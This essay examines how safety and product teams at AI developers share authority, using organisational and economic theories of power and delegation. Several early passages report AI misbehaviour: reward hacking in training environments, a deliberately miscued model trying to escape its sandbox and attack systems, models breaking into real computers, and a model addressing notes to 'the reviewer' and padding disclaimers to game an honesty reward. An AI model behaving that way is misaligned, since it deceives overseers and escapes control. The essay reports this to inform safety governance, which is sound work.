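# Safety Teams and Product Engineering at AI Developers: Authority, Influence and Results

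## What safety teams and product teams do, and how one can hold power over the other

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have both product teams and safety teams. Product teams train models, turn them into products, and are responsible for capability, launch dates, users or revenue. Safety teams are all those whose task is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model may do, whatever the company calls them. The two groups often have the same aims. For example, a model that cheats at its tasks is both a poor product and a hazard. They disagree about staff, computing power and time, and most sharply about whether a model may move to its next stage before the safety teams have finished their work on it.

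### From training plan to release

Developers first plan how much computing power to use, which data to include and which skills to train. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. It then goes through reinforcement learning in environments, each made up of a task, some tools and an automatic scorer, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Safety staff can ask the data team to leave out dangerous material, or argue for delaying a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

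The choice of training environments gets less attention. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat by rewarding a result that the model reached without doing the task. Engineers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in the spring, the company produced environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Their owners had to test and repair them, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

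Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computer system it ran in, and to attack other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers picked only faulty environments, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm the ordinary mix would have done. But they give safety staff a concrete reason to care about the choice of training environments, which engineers make long before anyone discusses a launch.

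During training, staff can test saved copies of the model and return to an earlier one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

Some of this testing follows from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that such policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development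 if the model has "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Staff then evaluate the model before release. They run automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws, and specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour by hand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the abilities a model shows in one round of testing as a lower bound on what it can do, so a clean result is only modest reassurance. After several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

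When tests reveal a danger, safety and product teams debate which safeguards to add, such as filters that block certain requests, limits on who gets access, or tighter isolation. Safety staff can then argue for launching under certain conditions, which is often easier to win than an argument against launching at all. Launch approval depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose residual risk is too high until further measures reduce it, and to documenting why it accepts the risk of any model it deploys.

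Safety staff continue their work after a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its employees access to a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions.

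Launch approval is the decision outsiders notice, but it is probably a poor time to start objecting, because by then the company has spent the money and may have promised a date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions" and proposes that companies also record the earlier ones, such as which environments staff filtered and which incidents they classed as minor.

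### The kinds of safety team

Alignment researchers study how to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions, and how to detect when they do not. They work closely with research teams because they need training runs to experiment on and their fixes change how a model learns.

Dangerous-capability evaluators measure whether a model could help someone carry out harm such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. They test the researchers' models, and their findings affect what the product teams may release. At OpenAI, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In the statement, OpenAI disputes the headline's claim.

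Safeguards and misuse teams build filters and find people who abuse the service. Their tools run inside the product and can annoy paying customers, so these teams are the closest to the product teams. Model behaviour policy staff write the rules for how a model should act, including what it refuses, how it handles delicate subjects and whether it may resist a shutdown. They also work between the two sides, because researchers train the model to follow the rules and users encounter the resulting behaviour.

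Security teams protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and increasingly keep the company's own models contained. They usually serve the whole company, and can direct much of its work. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its former work. Security teams may get such backing more easily than other safety teams because a stolen model hurts the company as well as the public.

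### What it means to hold power

The vocabulary for these relations comes mostly from the study of organisations.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The chain of managers who set a team's budget, pay and priorities | The head of product decides a safety tester's bonus. |
| Formal authority | The recognised right to decide, as written in a policy, contract or law | A company policy gives the chief executive the last word on launches. |
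| Real authority | Effective control over what the company decides, whoever holds the right on paper | The chief executive signs whatever the head of testing proposes, because nobody else understands the tests. |
| Veto | The right to stop a training run or release without another manager's consent | The head of safety cancels a launch, and the head of product cannot overrule her. |
| Advisory role | The right to recommend, with the decision left to someone else | A safety group recommends a month's delay, and the chief executive launches anyway. |
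| Release gate | A point that a model may not pass until someone has done a stated check and signed it off | No model reaches customers before two biologists sign its test report. |
| Independence | A safety team's freedom from the managers whose work it judges, in reporting line, budget and careers | The board of directors, and not the head of research, sets the testers' budget and promotions. |
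| Embedding | Placing safety staff inside the teams that build the model or product | A misuse specialist joins the engineers of a coding assistant and attends their planning meetings. |

A veto carries much more formal authority than an advisory role. The internal group that oversees OpenAI's framework is advisory. It "makes expert recommendations", and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count recommending as a form of control. Real authority can differ from formal authority, however. An adviser whose advice the chief executive always takes has more say over releases than someone who has a veto but is afraid to use it.

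In a small case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers held the real authority over this check because they could declare a flag mistaken. Anthropic has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing flags.

Outsiders cannot easily see who holds real authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". To measure authority, they would count the decisions that changed after a challenge rather than the number of stops, since a product team that repairs a model when a safety colleague objects leaves nothing to veto.

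### Three basic arrangements

A company can give safety staff their own department, whose head reports to the chief executive or the board. The best reason to do so is that people judge a risk more freely when they do not work for those who want to take it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) bases this argument on other high-risk industries, where such separation can keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and finds that most AI developers have documented no equivalent. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the condition that the pay and promotion of people who challenge a decision must not depend on it going through.

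A separate safety department usually hears of decisions late, and engineers may come to treat it as an opponent. In 2024 OpenAI folded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, into its wider research division. Several safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, in part because it can create "an us-versus-them dynamic". The team also seems to have had little influence. Jan Leike, its departing co-leader, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Because the team did research and did not approve launches, its history is only limited evidence of how well separate safety departments work.

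A safety specialist embedded in a product team learns of plans while they are still easy to change, and can often fix faults herself. But her manager also has a launch date to meet, which weakens her position. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy, transparency or safety of AI products. Many of these people had to work within timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams had set, and some could do only a surface-level check as a result.

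The remaining arrangement puts a safety department under the head of research. One manager then controls both the training run and the staff responsible for its safety, and can change the run without negotiating with other departments. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, its research chief, Mark Chen, pointed to faster training, shorter release cycles and "bigger coordination challenges around safety". The weakness is that the same manager is also responsible for progress in capability. When safety and capability conflict, that manager may settle the dispute without the chief executive or the board hearing of it.

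Companies can mix these forms, for example by placing alignment researchers under research and keeping security separate. They have also begun to bring in outsiders. Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its employees not to share model architectures with them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR said that OpenAI, which had run its own pilot, redacted some of the findings METR could share. Such evaluators' careers don't depend on the company they evaluate, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they can only look and warn, and have no veto.

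### Why safety is a hard function to give weight to

When a safety team prevents an attack or stops a model from escaping, nobody can point to the disaster it averted. People can see and date the disruption its work causes, such as three days of discarded training, a month-long freeze or a delayed launch. The team also has the problem that a delay that prevented a catastrophe looks the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing.

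A company can claim little even for a large safety effort. In its account of its spring freeze, Anthropic can say only that it suspects its quality control may have prevented more severe incidents. Its experiment with the 80 faulty environments was one way around this difficulty, because it deliberately produced, in simulation, some of the harm that the reviewers were there to prevent, but few safety measures can be demonstrated this way.

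In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Many of the studies describe leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The studies are mainly interviews in which staff describe their own treatment, so they are stronger evidence that these complaints are widespread than of what causes them. They also cover many companies besides the few that build the largest models.

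Safety teams are also at a disadvantage because nobody can say how much delay is enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause in training in August 2026 and argued that the aim is "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Safety staff therefore have to defend their judgement of what is enough each time, against people who can point to a launch date that everyone in the company knows.

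There are three competing views of the remedy. The first is that safety staff need independence and a veto, because people whose careers depend on a launch will find reasons to approve it. The second is that safety staff do the most good inside the teams that build models, where they can change a model before anyone has to stop it. The third is that neither arrangement lasts unless leaders or outside authorities back it, because whoever decides how the company is organised can change it.

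## Theories of why some departments have more power than others

Some departments get their way far more often than others at the same level of the organisation chart, even though their formal authority is equal. Sociologists call this a difference in horizontal power, and since the 1960s many of them have looked for its causes more in the work a department does than in the character of the person who runs it. A 1969 study of 217 executives in 109 companies gave some support to this approach. It found no evidence that a strong personality could win against a department with a strong base of power, according to Dulz (1976), in *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit Power*.

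These theories come from studies of factories, breweries, clinics and universities done long before AI developers had safety teams, so applying them to safety teams is an extrapolation.

### Crozier's maintenance workers

The best-known theory grew out of the sociologist Michel Crozier's account of a French tobacco monopoly in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules governed almost everything in the monopoly's plants except the machinery, which broke down unpredictably and which only the maintenance staff knew how to repair. *Horizontal Power Differences* (O'Byrne, 1996) recounts that these workers ranked low in the hierarchy but had great power over both production workers and managers. To protect that power, they worked by rule of thumb and destroyed written documents about maintenance so that nobody else could learn the job.

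David Hickson, a British researcher, learned of Crozier's idea from a footnote in an American textbook about a forthcoming book that would link power to the control of uncertainty. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalls proposing to a new research team at the University of Alberta that they develop and test the idea. They added ideas from other published work, including Joan Woodward's observation that manufacturing firms tended to have one function that most affected their success and survival.

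### The strategic contingencies theory

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) starts from the fact that departments depend on one another because they divide a company's work. It defines a contingency as something on which another department's work depends, and calls it strategic if it matters a great deal to the organisation. According to the theory, the departments that control the most important contingencies have the most power.

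Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that party A has power over party B to the extent that B depends on A for something B wants. B depends on A less when B can get it elsewhere. Hickson and colleagues extended this argument to whole departments and named three variables, one of which has two parts.

**Coping with uncertainty** means sparing other departments the effects of events they cannot predict. A department can prevent the uncertainty, forecast it so that others can prepare, or absorb it when it comes. A purchasing department, for example, might sign a long contract that fixes the price of steel, warn the factory of a coming shortage, or find another supplier at short notice. A department gains power by giving colleagues something close to certainty, so that they can get on with their own work, and not just by having an unpredictable job.

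**Centrality** is a department's place in the flow of work. Its two parts are pervasiveness, the number of other departments its work connects with, and immediacy, how quickly the organisation's main work would suffer if the department stopped. A department can be high in one and low in the other. In O'Byrne's example, a finance department deals with everyone through the budget but could stop budgeting for some time without halting the factory. A unit that orders stock may deal with few colleagues, but production ends when the stock runs out.

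**Substitutability** is how easily the organisation could get the same work done by someone else. A department is easier to replace when its work is routine. Crozier's maintenance workers would have lost much of their control if the monopoly had introduced preventive maintenance, because regular checks would have removed much of the uncertainty that only they could handle.

The variables work in combination. The theory predicts that a department will have little power if it copes very well with an uncertainty that affects nobody else, or if it does essential work that an outside contractor could take over.

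### How the theory did in tests

The Alberta team tested the theory on small breweries and packaging factories. Hickson says they chose these because each had the same easily understood set of departments. Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the results in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (1974). Dulz, who describes the study in detail, says the sample was seven manufacturing firms.

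The researchers measured power by who influenced decisions in 17 specific areas, rather than relying on a general question about who was powerful. For substitutability, they recorded how much education, experience and training a department's jobs required, how hard the jobs were to fill, whether the law restricted who could do them, and how much of the work the firm contracted out. For pervasiveness, they counted the connections between a department's tasks and those of other departments.

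Production was the most powerful department. Coping with uncertainty contributed most to power, followed by immediacy, difficulty of replacement and pervasiveness. No single variable was strongly related to power on its own, which is roughly what a theory about combinations of variables would predict. The sample was only seven firms of two kinds, so the exact order of the variables is uncertain.

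Later tests supported parts of the theory. Cohen and Lachman (1988) studied 27 units in nine Israeli health clinics and found that coping and pervasiveness were significantly related to power, although pervasiveness had been the weakest variable in the factories. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version of the theory among 54 administrators at five universities.

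Dulz's own results give less support to the idea that uncertainty is the source of power. He surveyed the chief executive and the heads of sales, manufacturing and engineering in each of twelve manufacturing firms. A department had more power when executives thought that other departments' tasks depended heavily on it. He found no significant relationship between power and how uncertain or difficult a department's task seemed. When a firm's whole environment looked turbulent, no single department could claim to be controlling the uncertainty, and power depended more on which departments the others needed for their daily work. The same could well be true of an AI developer, where research, demand, regulation and rivals' plans are all uncertain.

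A survey that the American sociologist Charles Perrow published before the theory appeared is harder to reconcile with it. He asked 2,633 people in twelve manufacturing companies, each with at least 1,000 employees, to judge the power of the main departments. According to *Power within organizations* (2012), sales came first in ten of the companies, production was usually second, finance commonly third, and research and development almost always last.

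Research's last place is surprising, since it deals with some of the least predictable work in a company. Perrow had expected sales to lose its advantage in firms with non-routine work, but it did not. He concluded that departments which already have power can manipulate the source of uncertainty. They may make their own field seem uncertain when it is not, as Crozier's workers did by removing information from the files, or "steer the organization into areas where the uncertainty will be in their hands". At an AI developer, a product leader might similarly persuade everyone that the main uncertainty is what a competitor will launch next, when it could as easily be what the company's own model might do.

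Sales had the most power in Perrow's firms, and production had the most in those studied by Hinings and colleagues. Dulz suggests that the firms may have faced different markets, which neither study described. The method probably matters too, because Perrow asked people to rank departments by power without defining it. Upper managers ranked sales first but middle managers ranked finance first, perhaps because finance controlled the money middle managers needed to carry out their plans.

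A 1989 study by Ran Lachman produced the result most damaging to the theory. He measured the theory's variables and departmental power twice, two years apart, and found the expected relationship both times. But after he controlled for each department's initial power, changes in the variables did not explain its later power. Past power was the best predictor. Lachman suspected that coping, centrality and difficulty of replacement are signs of a department's power rather than its source. O'Byrne offers a milder reading, that colleagues may need more than two years to notice that a department has become more important. Either way, a company that gives its safety team a more central position shouldn't expect the team to gain influence quickly.

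### Who gets scarce money

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed a related theory, resource dependence, in which power goes to the departments that bring in the resources the organisation values most. Bringing in resources is similar to coping with uncertainty, if the uncertainty is whether the organisation will have enough of what it needs. But Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that departments use their power to get more resources.

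Pfeffer and Salancik (1974), in *Organisational Decision Making*, tested this on budgets at the University of Illinois. They measured each department's power by interviewing department heads and, separately, by using records to count its seats on major university committees. The two measures agreed well enough for them to suggest that a researcher could study a university's politics from records alone.

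They then found that a department's budget allocation was more strongly related to its power than to its workload, national rank or faculty size. They also followed each department over time to see whether its budget and teaching staff rose and fell with the amount of teaching it did. The more powerful the department, the less its resources depended on workload and student demand, so weak departments had to teach more students to get more money.

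In a companion paper on the same university, also from 1974, they asked where departments got their power. The best predictor was a department's ability to win outside grants and contracts, followed closely by its national prestige and the relative size of its graduate programme. Power brought resources, which departments used to gain more power.

The departments also disagreed about how to divide the budget. Those with many students favoured dividing it by student numbers, and those with large grants favoured dividing it by grants. O'Byrne, drawing on a later discussion of the study, reports that powerful faculties had benefited from a budget tied to student numbers until enrolments shifted sharply towards less powerful ones. A directive then cut the link between enrolment and money.

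*Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985) reviewed several studies of large research universities and found a significant relationship between power and resources in each one. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) adds that bargaining between coalitions shows most clearly in budgets when money is relatively scarce. When money is plentiful, a university can keep everyone content by following its usual procedures.

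Applying this to AI developers calls for caution, because university departments mostly work side by side and compete mainly over a common budget. In a manufacturing firm, departments pass work to each other, and Dulz notes that Hinings and colleagues found less concern there with dividing resources and more with policy. Teams at an AI developer hand models to one another but also draw on a common supply of computing power. Resource dependence theory seems most likely to explain how that supply is divided. It implies that safety researchers will have trouble getting a share when computing power is short, because their work seldom brings in revenue. They would do better if the company came to depend on something they do bring in, such as the confidence of a regulator or a large customer.

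### A worked comparison of two teams

A hypothetical AI developer has a dangerous-capability evaluation team and a model-serving engineering team, which keeps the released model running for customers. At first, the company is not required to evaluate a model before releasing it. Then a law takes effect requiring a signed evaluation before any release, and nothing else changes. The ratings below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

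| Variable | Evaluation team before the law | Evaluation team after the law | Serving team, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with uncertainty for others | Medium | High | High |
| Pervasiveness | Low | Medium | High |
| Immediacy | Low | High before a launch, low at other times | High |
| Difficulty of replacement | Medium | Medium, but it depends on who may sign | Medium |

The serving team handles surges in demand and hardware failures. Sales, customer support and the product teams all depend on it, and customers notice within minutes if it stops. Other engineers could learn its work, but it would take time. Before the law, the evaluation team also deals with a serious uncertainty, but its colleagues can train, package and sell a model without resolving it, and the launch could go ahead even if the whole team were away for a month.

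The law makes other departments need the team's report. The company can no longer be sure it may launch until the evaluators decide. Legal, marketing and model-serving staff have to plan around the date the evaluators sign, so the team is connected to more of the company. Immediacy changes most, because a missing evaluator now stops a launch at once, although the day after the launch her absence matters no more than it did before the law.

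Whether the team becomes harder to replace depends on the details of the law. Emerson listed four ways one party can escape dependence on another: it can do without what the other provides, get it elsewhere, provide it itself or force the other to hand it over. The law rules out only the first. If it accepts a signature from any outside laboratory, the company can look for a quicker or more lenient one. If it lets product engineers sign, they can evaluate their own model. And if the head of product sets the evaluators' pay, he can press them to sign. None of the theory's variables covers this kind of pressure.

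The law in this example also requires only that someone sign an evaluation, whatever its findings. It gives the team power over when a launch happens, but much less over whether it happens. A standard list of tests would weaken the team further, because routine work is easier to give to someone else.

Outside changes appear to have moved power between departments in this way before. Dulz cites a firm where accounting was the most influential department during the Depression, purchasing overtook it when materials ran short after the war, and marketing gained influence once the shortages eased. This evidence is anecdotal, and Lachman's result suggests that such shifts may take years.

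### Three objections

Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argue that a department's power comes from the way the division of labour ties the whole organisation's work together, and report findings that support this. They object to explaining power by exchange, in which two departments bargain and the one that needs the other less has more power. On their account, understanding the relationship between any two departments requires knowing where both stand in the whole system.

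If power comes from exchange, a safety team can gain some by doing favours, such as lending an expert to a product team that later owes it a hearing. If power comes from workflow, favours achieve little, and the team needs to be responsible for a step that every model must go through. Hickson and colleagues' theory already includes workflow, under the name of centrality, but Hinings and colleagues found that coping mattered more than either part of centrality. Dulz's results are closer to Astley and Zajac's position, so the evidence does not settle whether exchange or workflow matters more.

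The sociologist Stewart Clegg's more basic objection, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, is that the theory explains only the influence of managers within a context of power that it takes for granted. By the time departments compete over contingencies, someone has already decided which departments exist, what the organisation is for and who can dismiss whom. At an AI developer, those earlier decisions would include whether to build the most capable models at all. Because the theory takes that decision as given, it can explain why a safety team lost an argument over a launch date, but not why the argument did not extend to whether to build the model.

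Hickson and colleagues had conceded part of Clegg's criticism in advance. *Horizontal Power Differences* (O'Byrne and Leavy, 1997) reports that they admitted their model erred on the side of simplicity so that they could test it, and that they warned against assuming a distribution of power is good for an organisation because it fits the theory. Clegg's criticism limits what the theory can explain, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong about departments.

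Steven Lukes's argument is more of a problem for the tests. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already argued that people exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes added that power can also shape what people believe and want, so that they accept the existing order because they can "imagine no alternative" to it. Researchers who measure power by influence over decisions, as Hinings and colleagues did, count only questions that somebody raised. A safety team could win every discussion about which filters to add and still have little power, if nobody asks whether the company should train the model.

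Controlling information is one way to exercise hidden power, and it leaves some evidence. O'Byrne describes Andrew Pettigrew's study of a disputed purchase of computer equipment. One participant stood between the suppliers, the company's rival factions and the board, and passed on favourable information about one side and unfavourable information about the other, and the favoured side won. Hidden power is usually difficult to study, though, because silence may mean that someone suppressed a question or that everyone agreed on the answer. Perrow's method of asking people who is powerful may detect some of it, but it mixes several meanings of "powerful".

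### What this implies for safety teams

The theory predicts that safeguards and security teams have the most power, because their failures disrupt the product quickly and affect many other teams. It predicts that alignment researchers have the least, because a delay in their results may not affect anyone else's work for months. OpenAI's superalignment team, which did research and approved no launches, fits this prediction, though such a fit is easy to find in hindsight. The theory also predicts that safety teams gain power from checks early in a model's development. In 2026, when Anthropic required a new certification for each repaired training environment, the people who certified the environments could delay the next training run.

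A second prediction is that safety teams' power should rise after an incident and fade during a quiet period, even if their own work kept the period quiet. Dulz asks how colleagues can tell whether a department removed an uncertainty or the situation was never very uncertain, and concludes that coping with uncertainty brings power only if others recognise it. Everyone in Crozier's plants could see a broken machine start again, but safety teams seldom get such recognition.

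The theory also implies that safety staff can lose influence by sharing what they know. The maintenance workers stayed powerful by keeping their knowledge to themselves. A safety team that writes down its methods, automates its tests and teaches engineers to run them makes models safer, but it also becomes easier to replace. A specialist embedded in a product team may also be easier to replace, because although they have more daily connections with the engineers, the engineers may find one person easier to do without than a department with its own tools and methods. A company that wants its safety staff to share their knowledge probably has to protect their influence in another way, such as by giving them a formal right to decide, which economists have modelled separately.

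The biggest factor these theories omit is what leaders believe. Cathy Enz found in 1986 that departments had more power when their values resembled those of senior management. She argued that a company's critical uncertainties are partly a matter of interpretation, and that the department that defines them gains power. On this view, a chief executive who is convinced that a model might be dangerous makes the evaluation team important before any law does. If the chief executive thinks the danger is remote, the same team can have little influence.

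O'Byrne and Leavy found something related in three companies, which they described under pseudonyms. At Ownco, a direct-marketing business, managers agreed that its reputation with consumers was critical, but they saw little or no difference in power between departments. The chief executive took part in every decision and kept most of the critical work for himself. Profco, a retail distributor of similar age and size, had a professional manager who set criteria and mostly stepped in only for exceptions. Its sales and marketing department dominated, much as the theory predicts. At Transco, a computer company whose departments had little to do with each other, managers agreed that some departments were more powerful but not on which ones.

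The researchers conducted only four or five in-depth interviews per company and call their explanations tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, the theory should work best at AI developers whose chief executives leave disputes to the departments. Where the chief executive personally settles most disputes, a safety team's power should depend less on its place in the workflow than on whether the chief executive takes its side.

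## Economic models of advice, veto and independence

A chief executive who settles every dispute still depends on people who know the AI model better than she does. Economists describe such relationships mathematically, assuming that each person does what best serves their own goals, given what the others are likely to do. Four economic theories are relevant to safety teams, though the economists had corporate divisions, building contractors, courts and trading floors in mind. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

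### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked when people with the right to decide simply approve what their subordinates propose. In their theory, a principal holds that right and an agent investigates the options. Here the principal is an executive, and the agent is a safety team investigating ways to handle a new AI model, such as launching it with extra filters, offering it to a few customers first or testing it for another month.

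All the options look alike at first. Each party chooses how much effort to spend studying them, and either learns exactly what every option is worth or learns nothing. At least one option is so bad for each party that neither would choose at random. Doing nothing is worth zero to both.

If the executive becomes informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the team recommends. If only the team becomes informed, she adopts the team's favourite, because their interests overlap enough to make it better for her on average than doing nothing, and choosing for herself would risk the disastrous option. The team then has real authority without formal authority. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

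The payoffs are:

Executive: u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Team: u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u_P, u_A | The average payoff to the executive (principal) and to the team (agent) |
| E, e | The probability that the executive, or the team, becomes informed |
| B, b | What the executive's favourite option is worth to her, and the team's favourite to the team |
| α | The share of B that the executive gets, on average, from the team's favourite |
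| β | The share of b that the team gets, on average, from the executive's favourite |
| g_P(E), g_A(e) | What it costs each party in effort to reach that probability |

In each equation, the first term covers the cases where the executive is informed, and the second covers the cases where only the team is informed. The third subtracts the cost of effort. If α were 1, the team would always want what the executive wants.

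The team in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the executive's probability of being informed and e is the team's. If e is 0.6, the team decides 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6) under a busy executive with an E of 0.2, and 18 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.6) under an attentive one with an E of 0.7.

But the team will not work equally hard for both executives. It chooses its effort so that (1 − E)b = g_A′(e), where the left-hand side is the benefit of a slightly better chance of being informed and the right-hand side is the cost. The benefit shrinks as E grows because knowledge is worth less to a team that expects its boss to overrule it. If b is 1 and effort costs ⅔e², the condition becomes e = 0.75(1 − E). The team's chance of being informed is still 0.6 under the busy executive, but only 0.225 under the attentive one.

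The table gives the results for B = 100, α = 0.7 and β = 0.5. It also shows what happens if the executive gives the team the formal right to decide, while her own chance of being informed stays the same.

| | Busy executive (E = 0.2) | Attentive executive (E = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive holds the right to decide** | | |
| Team is informed | 60% | 22.5% |
| Team in effect decides | 48% | 7% |
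| Nobody is informed | 32% | 23% |
| Executive's average gain, before her cost of effort | 53.6 | 74.7 |
| **Team holds the right to decide** | | |
| Team is informed, and so decides | 67.5% | 49% |
| Executive's average gain, before her cost of effort | 53.8 | 70.0 |

The attentive executive gains more than the busy one, but less than the 82.6 she would have gained if the team's chance of being informed had stayed at 0.6. In this example, the busy executive loses nothing by giving the team the right to decide, and little changes, because the team already made most of the decisions. When the attentive executive gives the team that right, the team's chance of being informed more than doubles, but she loses some of her gain. In the full theory, she would also study the options less once she had given up the right to choose.

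These results apply to the search for something nobody can specify in advance. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes people behave better when the executive already knows what misconduct looks like, such as skipping a required test.

Subordinates gain real authority when their superior has too many people to supervise or too little time before a decision. Executives at a fast-growing AI developer face both conditions, but this need not give the safety team more authority. An overloaded executive tends to approve whatever plan an informed subordinate proposes, and for a launch that subordinate may well be the head of product.

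The right to decide also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the team has early information that would make the executive's own study easier. The team gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e. In the example β is 0.5, so the team under the busy executive does better to keep quiet, because an informed executive would start overruling the team. A team that holds the right to decide does not face this risk, so formal authority should make safety staff more open with their superiors when interests differ widely.

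An executive has reason to delegate decisions that matter little to her, or on which she trusts the other party. The release of a flagship AI model matters to her, so she has little reason to delegate it to the safety team if she doubts that the team shares her aims. She is more likely to let the team decide smaller questions, or to let it act without prior approval while she keeps the power to reverse its decisions at some loss. Aghion and Tirole call the second arrangement contingent delegation. Under it, she intervenes only when the disagreement would do enough harm to justify that loss.

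### One manager, two tasks

Aghion and Tirole's basic theory assumes that the agent does not respond to money. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is mainly about pay. It examines an employee who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some results better than others. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

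Suppose a manager is responsible for both the speed and the safety of a project, and the company can measure speed perfectly but safety not at all. The best bonus for each unit of effort on speed is then:

bonus = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ is what one more unit of work on speed is worth to the company, B₂ is what one more unit of work on safety is worth, and k is how much safety work the manager drops for each extra unit of work on speed. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and k is one half, the best bonus is 2.5 per unit of work on speed, although each unit is worth 10. If B₂ rises to 20, the best bonus is zero. When the measure of speed is unreliable and the manager dislikes uncertain pay, any positive bonus should be smaller.

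If an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on safety, any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the manager's effort away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the project is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, the company should pay a fixed salary with no bonus. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that within that limit a salaried manager will divide the time as the employer asks.

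Promotion or the chief executive's good opinion can have the same effect as a cash bonus if it depends on launch dates. This is an argument against giving one manager responsibility for both capability and safety, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The argument is weaker if the manager cares about safety without being rewarded for it, because k is then likely to be small.

A company can respond by weakening the reward for speed or by dividing the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a company dividing many small tasks between two people should make only one person responsible for each task. It should give the most easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weaker incentives. This holds even if both people are equally good at every task.

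At an AI developer, however, some safety work cannot be separated from engineering. An engineer building a training environment determines whether it rewards cheating, and giving a colleague the title of safety reviewer does not remove that responsibility. Inventing a safety score does not help much either, because a manager whose bonus depends on how many tests a model passes has a reason to concentrate on those tests, much as the teachers do.

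### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Dividing the work gives people opposed aims, which may itself be useful. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision maker might prefer two partisan investigators to one neutral one. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument.

The decision maker can keep the current plan or depart from it in one of two directions. For a release, the plan might be to launch on a set date with agreed safeguards. Evidence that the safeguards are too weak would justify a delay, and evidence that they are needlessly strict would justify an earlier or looser launch. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the plan stands. Looking for either kind takes the investigator effort K and may turn up nothing.

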